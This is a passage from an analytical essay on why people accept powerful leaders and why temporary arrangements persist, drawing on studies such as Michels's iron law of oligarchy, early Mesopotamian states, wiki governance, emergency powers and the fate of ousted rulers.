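Powers and Lehmann say that followers tolerate a leader's growing power voluntarily, but they use "voluntarily" in an unusual sense. In their simulation, followers who tolerate the leader have more surviving children than those who don't. Nobody believes a justification or weighs up the options. Powers and Lehmann expect that learning and imitation would lead to much the same outcome faster, which is plausible, but they didn't simulate it. They also fix the leader's coercive power within each run, whereas a real leader could increase it by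 spending his surplus on guards.

Some archaeological evidence fits the model. In Peru, early states arose in narrow valleys where farmers had nowhere else to go, but they formed less readily in the Amazon basin, which had plenty of land. But Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014) quotes Boehm as saying that researchers have good descriptions from before and after the transition, but nothing from the transition itself.

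People can also accept leaders without accepting one leader for good. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) simulated groups that could have no leader, a single long-term leader, or a series of leaders who replaced one another. Inequality in the relationships between individuals helped determine which of these a group had.

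### Government as a wanted service

Ancient Iraq provides a rare test of whether people wanted government or had it forced on them. Around 2850 BC, a river in southern Iraq broke through its banks and changed course. The land was too dry to farm without irrigation, so farmers along the old course had to move away or dig canals. To build a long canal, several communities had to cooperate, but they had no reliable way to hold one another to an agreement.

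*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) uses this accidental change in the river's course to compare two theories of why states formed. If elites founded states to extract taxes, states should have appeared where the land still had water and farmers had something worth taking. If communities founded them to solve a shared problem, states should have appeared where the river had moved away.

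Allen and colleagues divided the region into squares five kilometres wide and followed them through five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BC. They compared the change in squares that lost their river with the change in squares whose access to water stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out permanent differences between places and any changes that affected them all. It works only if both sets of squares would have developed in the same way had the river not moved. Nobody can check that directly, but the two sets had developed similarly until then.

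| Outcome | Estimated effect of losing the river | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 percentage points | 6% |
| Square has a canal nearby | +12 percentage points | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +11 percentage points | 14% |
| Nearest city has clay tablets, mostly records of tribute | +21 percentage points | 19% |

Most of the first result comes from new states forming rather than old ones expanding. Losing the river raised the chance of belonging to a state by 22 percentage points where settlements lay in a line that a single canal could serve, but had roughly no effect elsewhere. This difference is hard to explain with a theory based only on extraction.

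These governments seem to have had little power to give orders. The head of the ruling family, the *lugal* or "big man", had no enforceable authority over individuals. He worked through the heads of other extended families, who probably made decisions together with assemblies. Allen and colleagues note that Weber would have called such states *patrimonial*, because officials owed their positions to who they were and whom they could influence. In Weber's bureaucratic state, the office exists separately from whoever holds it.

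The study has thousands of observations but only a handful of new states, so a few local accidents could have affected the results. The ancient borders are also partly guesswork, although Allen and colleagues found a similar effect when they used the locations of public buildings instead.

A canal that people want can also make it harder for them to leave, since farmers who depend on it can't take it with them. The study is good evidence of why these governments began, but it doesn't show that they stayed benign. Allen and colleagues cite historians who report that assemblies disappeared and slavery became more central from about 2000 BC. Heldring writes in Broadstreet's *The origins of government and the state* that the early states gradually accumulated power, until they could repress people as well as serve them. But the states also continued to serve people. Across all six river shifts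 in the region's history, most of them under established states, losing the river raised the chance of having a canal by 11 percentage points.

### Making peace with what one can't leave

In Powers and Lehmann's simulation, tolerance grows over many generations as leaving becomes more dangerous. Psychologists have tested whether people's attitudes can shift similarly within minutes. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010), in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, told some participants that their country was difficult to leave. These participants defended the country's system more strongly, even on matters unrelated to leaving, such as relations between men and women. A second experiment suggested that they were motivated to see the system as legitimate, and a third found a similar effect when the system was the participants' own university.

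In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, Laurin says that people tend to accept what they are stuck with. She adds that they sometimes want a thing more because they can't have it. A theory that allows for both reactions has to predict when each will occur, because otherwise it can explain any result.

If the finding is right, it matters a great deal for gradual power, because a leader who made it harder to leave would gain approval without earning it. But one of the experiments had only 28 participants, all Canadian women, split into two groups of 14. A study that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, which is huge for the effect of a short paragraph. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

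The third experiment replicated the finding in a new setting, but the same team ran it. Independent tests of related claims have mostly failed to support them. *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments with large samples, did not find an effect that Kay, Laurin and two colleagues had reported, in which reading about order makes people keener to pursue their goals. Mark Brandt (2013) used surveys of more than 150,000 people to test whether disadvantaged groups see their society as more legitimate than advantaged groups do, as some versions of this theory predict. He mostly found the reverse or almost no difference. Neither test concerned restrictions on leaving, so neither refutes Laurin and colleagues' result, but that result is best treated as an interesting possibility.

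### Emergency as a justification

An emergency is one of the best reasons a leader can give for taking more power. Constitutions often allow leaders to declare one, so the extra powers come with what Weber would call legal legitimacy. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 declarations and identifies 115 of them (about 13%) as unlawful, so most leaders who declare an emergency evidently don't need to break the law.

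*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75% for the same number of countries over the same years. Both figures are relative increases. If 4 in 100 democracies would normally decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise that to 7, so most democracies under an emergency would still not decline that year.

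It is much less clear that the emergencies cause the decline. A war or an uprising can damage a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. Or a leader who already intends to weaken the courts may use an emergency to do it, but might have managed without one. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government has used formal emergency powers but has also issued so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they write only that emergencies "coincide with" democratic decline.

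Separating emergencies by why they were declared is one way to investigate the cause. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) did this in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* for 170 countries, including autocracies, between 1960 and 2019. Democracy scores were lower when governments had declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest. Emergencies over terrorism made no difference, and those over natural disasters were associated with higher scores on most measures.

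Rydén and colleagues estimate that declaring an emergency after a disaster, such as an earthquake, goes with a rise of 0.22 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that declaring an emergency is not enough on its own to damage a democracy. But that estimate is suspiciously large, since the occurrence of a disaster goes with a rise of only 0.013, and a few unusual countries may be responsible for much of the gap. By contrast, IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, which uses data on nearly 100 democracies, reports that repeated disasters can lead to democratic decline, especially in states that are bad at responding to public grievances. It attributes the decline mainly to emergency measures that are difficult to reverse.

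The reason for an emergency probably matters more than the declaration. A flood gives a government grounds to requisition boats and close roads, but not to arrest its critics. When the emergency is mass protest, the people the government calls a threat are often its opponents, so it can use the emergency to justify force against people who could remove it from power.

### When acceptance is a sound judgement

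People can have good reasons to accept a powerful leader. The followers in Powers and Lehmann's simulation initially do better than people without a leader, even when the leader takes a large share. Iraqi farmers who had lost their river got canals under a leader. People may likewise stay with an AI developer because its products work well, regardless of what the company says about its mission. To argue that these people chose wrongly, a critic would have to show that they had a better option.

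A sound judgement of a leader should respond to results. If people abandon a leader who stops delivering, they probably accepted that leader because they thought the leader was useful. If their approval holds up regardless of results, or rises because leaving has become harder, usefulness can't be the whole explanation. The emigration experiments by Laurin and colleagues would be so important if they held up because they changed what people believed about leaving, not how well the country served them.

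People can each make sound judgements and still end up with a result that nobody chose. In the simulation, each follower does well by accepting a leader, but every extra follower leaves less room for people who live without one. Once those people are gone, a follower who compares her options will still correctly decide to stay. Her great-grandmother could have lived on the same land without a leader, but the follower's only alternative is a dangerous journey to another leader, who might be just as greedy.

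## Why do temporary arrangements outlast their purpose?

Some followers stay because they have compared their options and found nothing better, but arrangements often continue without anyone making that comparison. The East India Company went on governing India after it had lost the right to trade there, and Roman emperors still celebrated the renewal of their terms after those terms had stopped expiring. This kind of persistence is easiest to study in organisations whose members fully intended to keep their leaders in check.

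### The iron law of oligarchy

In *Oligarchy*, an abridged version of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels explained how such members lose control anyway. His main case was the German Social Democrats, the first socialist party to reach a million members. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was a good test because it was committed to democracy. If a few officials came to run even this party, less idealistic organisations were unlikely to avoid the same outcome.

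The argument starts with size, because ten thousand members can't meet regularly in one place, and in 1911 they couldn't all have heard a speaker. So they delegate, at first very cautiously. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a leader to win four-fifths of the votes and to get a written authorisation signed by every member before negotiating over wages. Some early English unions chose their delegates by lot or had members take turns.

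These precautions lapse as the work gets harder. A delegate who negotiates contracts needs to know some law, so members stop leaving the choice to chance. In the early German movement, a local representative kept his ordinary job and did party business on the side. Full-time paid officials later took over most of this work, and from 1906 the party trained them at a school in Berlin. Of the school's 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour.

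By now the officials know more than the members and control much of what the members find out. Members get summary reports, while committees discuss the important questions in private. Experienced politicians know how to word a motion so that a hostile meeting will pass it. They can also press their critics to publish only in newspapers that the leadership controls. The members can still vote an official out, but they are poorly placed to judge when to do it.

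Habit then helps officeholders keep their posts. Michels wrote that "an election made for a definite purpose becomes a life incumbency", because delegates come to regard a post they have held for some time as their own. In parts of Germany, local leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and members often didn't notice.

Eventually only the leaders know how to do the job, so they can win arguments by offering to quit. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

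Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He meant that leaders as a group become irreplaceable. He admitted that individual leaders fall, but usually to rivals who then lead in the same way. Most of the steps toward oligarchy don't require anyone to be greedy for power, and each has a decent practical reason.

The weakness of Michels's theory is that he had an explanation for every case that seemed to contradict it. When miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1905 against their union leaders' wishes, he attributed it to a misunderstanding, because the leaders had been threatening a strike for months. When leaders gave in to their members, he thought they were mostly protecting themselves from younger rivals. If leaders who ignore their members and leaders who obey them both confirm the theory, it's hard to see what evidence could count against it.

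### A union with two parties

One clear exception casts doubt on a law that is supposed to cover every organisation. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described such an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956), which AcaWiki's *Union democracy* summarises as an extended rebuttal of Michels. They spent several years studying the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. The union had two lasting internal parties that competed in real elections, and sitting officers often lost.

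Lipset and his colleagues traced this to the printers' way of life. Many printers worked nights and so spent their free time with one another, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders didn't run. There they could hear criticism of the leadership and learn to organise people, so the leaders had no monopoly on information or skill. The officers also earned about as much as a well-paid printer, which made losing an election easier to bear.

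In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Lipset looked back on the study and stressed that people with similar personal traits behaved differently in different social settings. This counts against one of Michels's supporting claims, that ordinary members have a deep need to be led. But the researchers picked the union because it was unusual, and few workforces live as printers did. The case refutes the iron law's claim that oligarchy is inevitable, but leaves open how common it is.

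### Power in online communities

Wikis, which are websites that their readers write and edit, remove several obstacles that Michels thought made delegation unavoidable. Contributors don't need a hall to meet in, and they can all read the same discussion. A wiki can also have any number of administrators, the users who can delete pages and block people, at no material cost. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested whether a small group still takes charge.

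They started with 76,473 wikis hosted by a company called Wikia, on subjects such as video games and television shows. Most were tiny, so they kept only the 1% with the most contributors. After they dropped those with faulty data, 683 remained. They followed each wiki week by week until April 2010, covering about 33 million edits. They used statistical models to estimate what happened as a wiki gained contributors, holding constant its age, its number of pages and how busy it was that week.

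The clearest result is that a wiki with twice as many contributors had about 14% lower odds of appointing a new administrator in any given week. Seattle Wiki appointed none between late 2005 and 2010, although its membership kept growing.

Shaw and Hill also found that administrators in larger wikis did more of the editing on pages about rules and policy, and more often undid the work of experienced contributors. They took these reversals as a sign that the administrators' aims had diverged from everyone else's. They write that 1% more contributors went with increases of 3% and 5% in these two activities, but this appears to be a mistake. The coefficients in their results table imply increases of about 0.03% and 0.05%, so doubling the number of contributors would go with increases of only about 2% and 3%.

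They acknowledge that for a typical wiki these changes come to fractions of an edit per week. The fall in appointments is larger, but the median wiki had seven administrators and may not have needed an eighth. In an earlier case study of how Wikipedia makes decisions, Piotr Konieczny found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. The evidence from wikis therefore fits a mild drift towards oligarchy much better than an iron law. Wiki administrators also have little hold over anyone, because a dissatisfied group can freely copy the content and start again elsewhere.

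### How early luck can last

The administrators in Shaw and Hill's wikis often had their positions because they arrived first. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur, working with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, used a simple model to study when an early advantage lasts. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the urn holds r red balls and w white ones, the chance that the next added ball is red is

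r / (r + w).

Suppose the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one white, so the chance of drawing red rises from 50% to 67%. After a second red, it rises to 75%. If white then comes up, the urn holds three red and two white, and the chance falls to 60%.

These swings get smaller as the urn fills. When it holds 1,000 balls, one more can't move either colour's share by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares eventually settle, and at the outset every split is equally likely. The colour drawn first ends up with a majority three times out of four, but it doesn't drive the other colour out.

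A stronger kind of reinforcement does. Suppose that the chance depends on the squares of the numbers, so that it becomes r² / (r² + w²). A small lead now brings a more than proportional advantage:

| Balls in the urn | Chance of red, proportional rule | Chance of red, squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 white | 50% | 50% |
| 2 red, 1 white | 67% | 80% |
| 3 red, 1 white | 75% | 90% |
| 10 red, 1 white | 91% | 99% |

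Under the squared rule, every new ball is certain to be the same colour from some point on. The colour drawn first has a 54% chance of being drawn every time after that. Any power above 1 eventually leads to one colour taking every draw, while any power below 1 pulls the two colours back towards equal shares.

The powerful tend to get more powerful, but that alone doesn't lead to a single winner. If each gains in proportion to what it already has, the result can be a stable division among several of them. A single winner requires the leader to gain more than its proportional share, and whether AI companies are in that position has to be measured. The urn model also leaves out a good deal, including any way to remove balls, whereas voters, rivals and armies remove leaders quite often.

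Arthur identified four reasons a technology's advantage can keep growing. A large initial cost has to be paid only once, people get better at using what they already have, they benefit from using what others use, and they back whatever they expect to win. Economists call this effect *increasing returns*, and they call a process *path dependent* when early events shape its later outcome.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to this. A new party is worth little to its first supporters unless many others join, so established parties have a large advantage. Laws bind everyone, and people plan their lives around them. Winners can use their office to change the rules in their own favour, as the Wisconsin legislature did with its labour law. It is also hard to tell whether a policy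 has failed, because many other things affect the result.

Pierson thought that politics has weaker correctives than a market, where a badly run firm may lose its customers to a better one. A country has only one tax system at a time, so its citizens can't switch to a rival one. Politicians who need to win the next election have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits in twenty years. People who design institutions also often make them hard to change in order to bind their successors or themselves.

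The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have challenged some famous examples of lock-in, including the common claim that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although a better layout exists. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) showed that the evidence for the supposedly better layout was poor, and that some of it was linked to that layout's inventor. The same caution applies to institutions, which may sensibly keep an old arrangement because replacing it would be more trouble than it is worth. To show that an arrangement has outlived its purpose, a critic has to identify the purpose and check that it no longer exists.

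### The authority of an office

None of this explains why a person would defer to an arrangement that brings no benefit and carries no threat. In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker published experiments that isolate this kind of deference. They used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. People's estimates of how far it seems to move are easy to influence, because they have nothing to measure it against.

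Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had already used the illusion to create a small artificial tradition. In 1961 they planted assistants who gave exaggerated estimates, then replaced the group's members one at a time. The exaggeration survived for several "generations" after the last assistant left, but it gradually faded.

Zucker varied what participants believed about the person whose estimates they heard. Some thought this was just another person. Others learned that they and this person were members of the same organisation, and a third group also learned that the person held an office in it, with the title "Light Operator". The title gave no power to reward or punish anyone.

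Estimates lasted best when they came from the office-holder. Participants passed these estimates on to newcomers with less change, held to them more firmly when they returned for a later session, and resisted more when someone else tried to shift their view. Estimates from a fellow member lasted less well, and those from someone with no organisational role lasted least well.

This is a small-scale version of Weber's point that people can come to revere an office regardless of who holds it. It also suggests how a title might help a temporary leader, since decisions that began as one person's opinion become the way things are done. But the participants in Zucker's dark-room experiments had nothing to lose by agreeing. A farmer whose taxes double has a strong reason to question the official who doubled them, and the experiments can't show how much deference would remain in that situation.

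### Early leaders and later norms

Office-holders also learn from their predecessors what they can get away with. George Washington stepped down after two terms as president although no law required it, and later presidents followed the custom until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940. The United States then wrote a two-term limit into its constitution. Fuchs and Fukuda (2024), in *Shaping Institutions*, modeled this process to explain how countries with the same written rules can end up governed very differently.

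In each period of their model, a leader either respects the rules or abuses them. Respect brings a payoff of b, the benefit of holding office. Abuse brings b − (N + h), where N is the strength of the country's norms and h is the leader's honesty. Considering this payoff alone, a leader gains from abuse when N + h is below zero. The norms then change according to the rule

next N = (1 − δ) × N + δ × N₀ ± γ,

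with a plus if the leader showed respect and a minus if not. Here N₀ is the strength that the written rules provide on their own. The number γ measures how far one leader's conduct shifts the norms, and δ measures how quickly they drift back towards N₀.

Suppose that N₀ is 0, δ is 0.1, γ is 10 and leaders' honesty ranges from −30 to 30. For simplicity, suppose also that leaders think only about the present. The norms start at 0, so leaders with positive honesty respect the rules and the others don't. If leaders happen to respect the rules for four periods in a row, the norms rise to 10, 19, 27.1 and then 34.4. At that point even the least honest leader does better by respecting the rules, so the norms keep rising towards 100. If leaders instead abuse the office for four periods in a row, the norms fall to −34.4, and from then on even the most honest leader abuses it.

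If conduct had no effect on norms, N would stay at 0, and good and bad periods would alternate as leaders changed. They would also alternate if some leaders were so honest, or so dishonest, that no norm could sway them. With honesty ranging from −150 to 150, for instance, a thoroughly corrupt country would still occasionally get an honest leader. Early luck becomes permanent in this model only if everyone eventually yields to the prevailing norms.

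The full model also includes leaders who plan ahead and want to stay in office. Abuse may cause a scandal that forces a leader out if norms are strong, but it may help the leader rig the next election if they are weak. Term limits have mixed effects. Leaders in their final term may behave worse because they can't stay in office anyway, while a longer limit gives leaders more time to benefit from weakening the institution.

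Fuchs and Fukuda give the example of Argentina, which modelled its 1853 constitution on that of the United States but has since had more corruption and weaker courts. They also cite research on 91 transitions to democracy between 1974 and 2012. Democracy broke down or stagnated at a low level in 62 of them, 27 made major advances or were highly democratic from the start, and only two ended up in between. This fits the model, but countries would also cluster at the two extremes if they had differed in wealth or security from the beginning.

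The assumption that abuse weakens norms has some experimental support. In *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), some participants had the power to contribute too little to a common pot while forcing others to pay more. Nearly everyone thought this was wrong, but powerless participants who were randomly assigned to experience it judged it less harshly than those who were spared. The experiment measured what victims thought, whereas the model also requires later leaders to behave worse. *Why Institutions Endure*, a working paper from the Australian National University, makes the compatible argument that major reforms last only when norms change with them.

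### Does government shrink back after a crisis?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government expanded in each great crisis, such as the world wars and the Depression, and afterwards shrank only part of the way back. New agencies acquired staff and clients who wanted them to continue, and courts had approved powers that later governments could use again. Higgs also thought people got used to a larger government and stopped objecting to it.

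American federal spending gives mixed support to the idea that temporary arrangements outlast their purpose. Spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% at the height of the Second World War, but by 1948 it had fallen to about 11%, reversing more than nine-tenths of the increase. It rose again during the Korean War and then stayed at around 17%, but the Cold War continued, so much of the reason for the spending remained.

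Government can also grow substantially without a war, which makes the ratchet harder to test. Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht's *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000) reports that government spending grew from about 10% of the economy in 1913 to about 60% in 1980 in Sweden, and from about 8% to 31% in the United States. Sweden stayed out of both world wars. It did live through the Depression and wartime shortages, but most of the increase came in peacetime after 1960, when voters were choosing a larger welfare state. Some of the American increase would probably have happened without the wars too. A fair test of the ratchet has to compare the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached without one, which nobody can observe directly.

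Higgs cared more about the government's authority than its budget, and his case about authority is stronger. When Roosevelt closed the country's banks in March 1933, he relied on a 1917 law about trading with the enemy, though the fighting had stopped more than fourteen years earlier. In 1943 Congress required employers to deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still do. But the government dropped most wartime rationing and price controls within about two years of victory. Deducting tax from wages gave the Treasury a steady income and spared workers a large annual bill, while few people wanted to keep their ration books once goods were plentiful.

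## Why does a leader's departure become frightening?

Governments could drop wartime rationing because few people would miss it. An arrangement is much harder to end when followers fear losing something they rely on, or when the leader fears punishment afterwards.

### What followers stand to lose

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that it is a mistake to treat power as something a person simply has. A man may dominate his employees and defer to his bank manager, so it makes sense to ask only how much power he has over a particular person. Emerson's rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

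power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls as it gets easier for B to find the same thing elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula open because he thought it was an empirical question.

Suppose a baker buys flour from the only mill within reach, and earns £500 a week more from baking than he could from any other work. The miller can raise his prices or make other demands until they cost the baker nearly £500 a week, and the baker will still be better off accepting them. The baker has a little power too, because if he stopped buying, the miller would have to sell the flour further away and would lose £30 a week. The difference, £470, is what Emerson calls the miller's *power advantage*.

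A second mill now opens and charges the first mill's original price, but fetching the flour costs the baker an extra £40 a week. He wants flour as much as before, but the first miller can now impose only about £40 of extra costs before losing him, so the power advantage falls to £10. This happens even if the baker never buys from the second mill. It would not happen if the two millers agreed on their prices or if the second had no flour to spare.

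Dependence can also change without anyone planning it. Emerson imagined two children who take turns choosing the game because they have only each other to play with. If a third child moves in and befriends just one of them, the child with two friends needs the original playmate less. Emerson predicted that this child would slowly come to dominate the original playmate, even if neither understood why.

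Emerson thought that lopsided relationships were unstable because the weaker side can even them up. A baker who depends on one miller could bake less, help a rival miller get started, or join with the other bakers so that the miller has nobody else to sell to. He could also give the miller something the miller would hate to lose, such as the best seat at the bakers' annual dinner. Emerson saw prestige as a way for a group to keep its most useful members without giving up much. Giving prestige to a temporary leader could backfire, since a leader who enjoys the honours has one more reason to stay.

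People sometimes get used to the demands by changing their values so that obeying hurts less, which Emerson called *cost reduction*. They feel better, but they are as exposed to further demands as before.

### The threat of interrupting trade

The economist Albert Hirschman had already made a similar argument about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries may both gain from trade, but either government can stop it. The country that would suffer less from a stoppage can use that advantage to get its way, often without an explicit threat. Hirschman called this the *influence effect*.

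His main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2% of Germany's imports, so a stoppage would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. The German government often paid above world prices, partly through accounts that its trading partners could spend only on German goods. These apparently generous prices drew Bulgarian farmers away from other customers.

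An essay in American Affairs describes this as a deliberate pursuit of mastery over weaker states, and Eichengreen (2026) credits Hirschman with showing how a dominant state could structure its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more. But Hirschman also saw that ordinary trade between a big country and a small one creates some of this power even if nobody wants it, so dependence alone is poor evidence of a plan. A leader spending money to stop followers from developing alternatives would be better evidence.

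More than thirty years later, in *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his earlier work for making such dependence look too permanent. A big country's government pays little attention to trade that is trivial to it, while the small country has a strong reason to escape its dependence. The weaker side may therefore try harder and succeed. Hirschman's point also qualifies Emerson's rule, which predicts how much A could demand but not how determined A will be to keep B dependent. The point is less reassuring when the leader's own life depends on keeping control.

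In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that unhappy customers, members or citizens can either leave, which he called *exit*, or protest and try to change things, which he called *voice*. Protest carries more weight when people could leave. A miller, for example, will probably take a baker's complaints more seriously if the baker could buy from another mill nearby.

But when leaving is easy, protest can also weaken, because the people who care most may leave first. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers with most reason to complain had switched to road transport, and public funds covered the railway's losses, so it could survive without their money. A ruler may similarly be glad to see his critics go. In 1980 Cuba's government opened a port to people who wanted to leave, and about 125,000 did.

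### What happens to rulers after they leave

Many leaders live comfortably after losing office. Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015, according to Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016). But the same article reports that 23% of the Sub-Saharan African rulers who had lost power since the end of the Cold War went into exile, around 8% went to jail, and 5% were killed.

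*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of the leaders who left office according to the rules, for example by retiring or losing an election, 8% suffered exile, prison or death within a year. Of those removed against the rules, for example by a coup, revolt, assassin or foreign army, 80% did. In this group, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died by violence (these add up to 81% because of rounding).

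Goemans stopped counting after a year to exclude punishment for things leaders did after leaving, so he missed later trials. He also counted assassination as a way of losing office, so some of the deaths probably caused the leader's fall rather than followed it. The contrast is still very large without the deaths.

Although 92% of leaders who left by the rules were safe, many of them had lost elections or reached the end of a term, and had probably done little that a successor would want to punish. A dictator who has jailed his opponents can't assume he would be as safe if he retired. How a leader took power also matters. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza report in *Introducing Archigos* that, in a related dataset of leaders from 1875 to 2004, those who had come to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly.

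Fear of punishment appears to affect whether leaders leave office. *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010) examines presidents between 1960 and 2005 and concludes that whether they tried to stay past their terms depended partly on how likely they were to keep their assets and immunity after leaving.

A change in international law provides a sharper test. Leaders responsible for atrocities used to go into exile about as often as other leaders. OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* gives the examples of Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who retired to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda, who settled in a Saudi villa. In 1998, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. Krcmaric (2018) found in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that leaders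 responsible for atrocities have since been about six times less likely to flee abroad.

Because Krcmaric also tracked leaders who hadn't committed atrocities, a general decline in exile can't explain the result. But presumably few leaders have been responsible for atrocities since 1998, so a handful of cases could change the exact figure. Such leaders have reason to be wary of exile. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up three years later, and a UN-backed court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

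Leaders who can't leave safely may do more damage while they stay. Krcmaric finds that leaders responsible for atrocities are more likely to fight a civil war to the end if they see no safe exile, according to a review of his later book in the Foreign Service Journal (2021). Goemans argues that Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978 mainly to deal with a threat from his own army, after regiments loyal to his deputy had revolted. Debs and Goemans make the general point with a formal model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, in which leaders make peaceful concessions more readily when losing office would harm them less. But Krcmaric points out that the threat of prosecution may also deter some leaders from committing atrocities.

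Successors have reasons both to punish a fallen leader and to leave him alone. *I'll Be Back?* argues that exiled rulers can destabilise the countries they left, so a new government may regret having let one go. Yet Goemans and his co-authors found that recent transitions to democracy failed more often where the former autocrat was punished. Punishment may not have caused those failures, because the autocrats who provoked it may also have left the most divided countries. A leader considering resignation has to guess what his successors will decide, and he can't hold them to a promise once they have the army.

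### Does order need a leader?

Followers may be wrong about how bad life would be without their leader, but if the economic historian Charles Kindleberger was right, the followers of a leading power have good reason to dread its departure. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because the world economy had no leading power. In a crisis, he thought, some country has to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending abroad, and provide cash when banks panic. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford it, and the United States could afford it but wasn't willing. In 1930 the United States raised its tariffs instead, and other countries retaliated.

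The political scientist Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can survive a leading power's decline. He agreed that a dominant country makes it easier to set up rules for trade and money, but thought other countries could have their own reasons to maintain those rules.

Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both keep their tariffs low. If one raises its tariffs, it gains 5 that year, but the other retaliates and both get only 1 a year from then on. After two years the first country has 6, the same as if it had cooperated, and it falls another 2 behind each year after that. Countries that expect to keep trading can therefore cooperate without anyone in charge, if they agree on what counts as cheating and can detect it. Keohane argued that existing institutions help with both, and that keeping an institution is easier than creating one.

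The 1970s provided evidence for both sides. After the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed within two years. But the postwar trade agreement survived, and its members went on to cut tariffs further. This was an imperfect test of Keohane's argument, because the United States was a weaker leader but still led, with by far the largest economy.

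Kindleberger's case has problems too. In *Golden Fetters* (1992), Eichengreen showed that Britain had relied on help from others even before 1914. When Barings, a London bank, nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England borrowed gold from France. Eichengreen also blamed much of the Depression on the gold standard, the system that tied currencies to gold. Countries that abandoned this old arrangement earlier generally recovered sooner.

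Keohane's argument works best for ordinary trade, where countries deal with one another year after year and have time to retaliate. It works less well in a bank panic, which may be over in a week and takes somebody with a lot of cash to stop. Followers therefore have much more to fear when a leader leaves suddenly, during an emergency, and nobody else has learned the job than when they can prepare for the departure. They may also overestimate the danger if they consider only today's alternatives, because a leader's departure can create new ones, just as a second mill is more likely to open after the first has closed.

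### How the two fears feed each other

Followers' fear keeps a leader in office, and a long tenure usually gives him more reason to be afraid of leaving. A ruler who stays for twenty years makes more decisions that people resent, and he has probably pushed aside several rivals. Athens was in this position when Pericles warned that giving up its empire was unsafe.

A frightened leader can in turn make his followers more dependent on him. Suppose he jails his ablest deputy. His followers have lost the person best able to replace him, so they need the leader more. He has also made enemies of the deputy's friends, so leaving is more dangerous for him. Both he and his followers now have better reasons to want him to stay, and they may be right.

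A leader can create the same dependence by accident. She may handle every negotiation herself because she is good at it, and never train a successor. A company can do it by selling a product so good that its customers stop maintaining any alternative. Accidental dependence is easier to undo if the leader has harmed nobody, because she can retire safely and her followers only have to find a replacement. The followers of a man who jailed his deputy also have to persuade him that he will survive stepping down.

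Emerson's rule also applies to a leader who is afraid to leave office. He depends on the people who keep him there, so they have power over him. His generals and guards can demand money or a say in policy. But they will rarely use that power to make him resign, because many of them helped him do the things he fears punishment for.

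## When do small gains add up to dominance?

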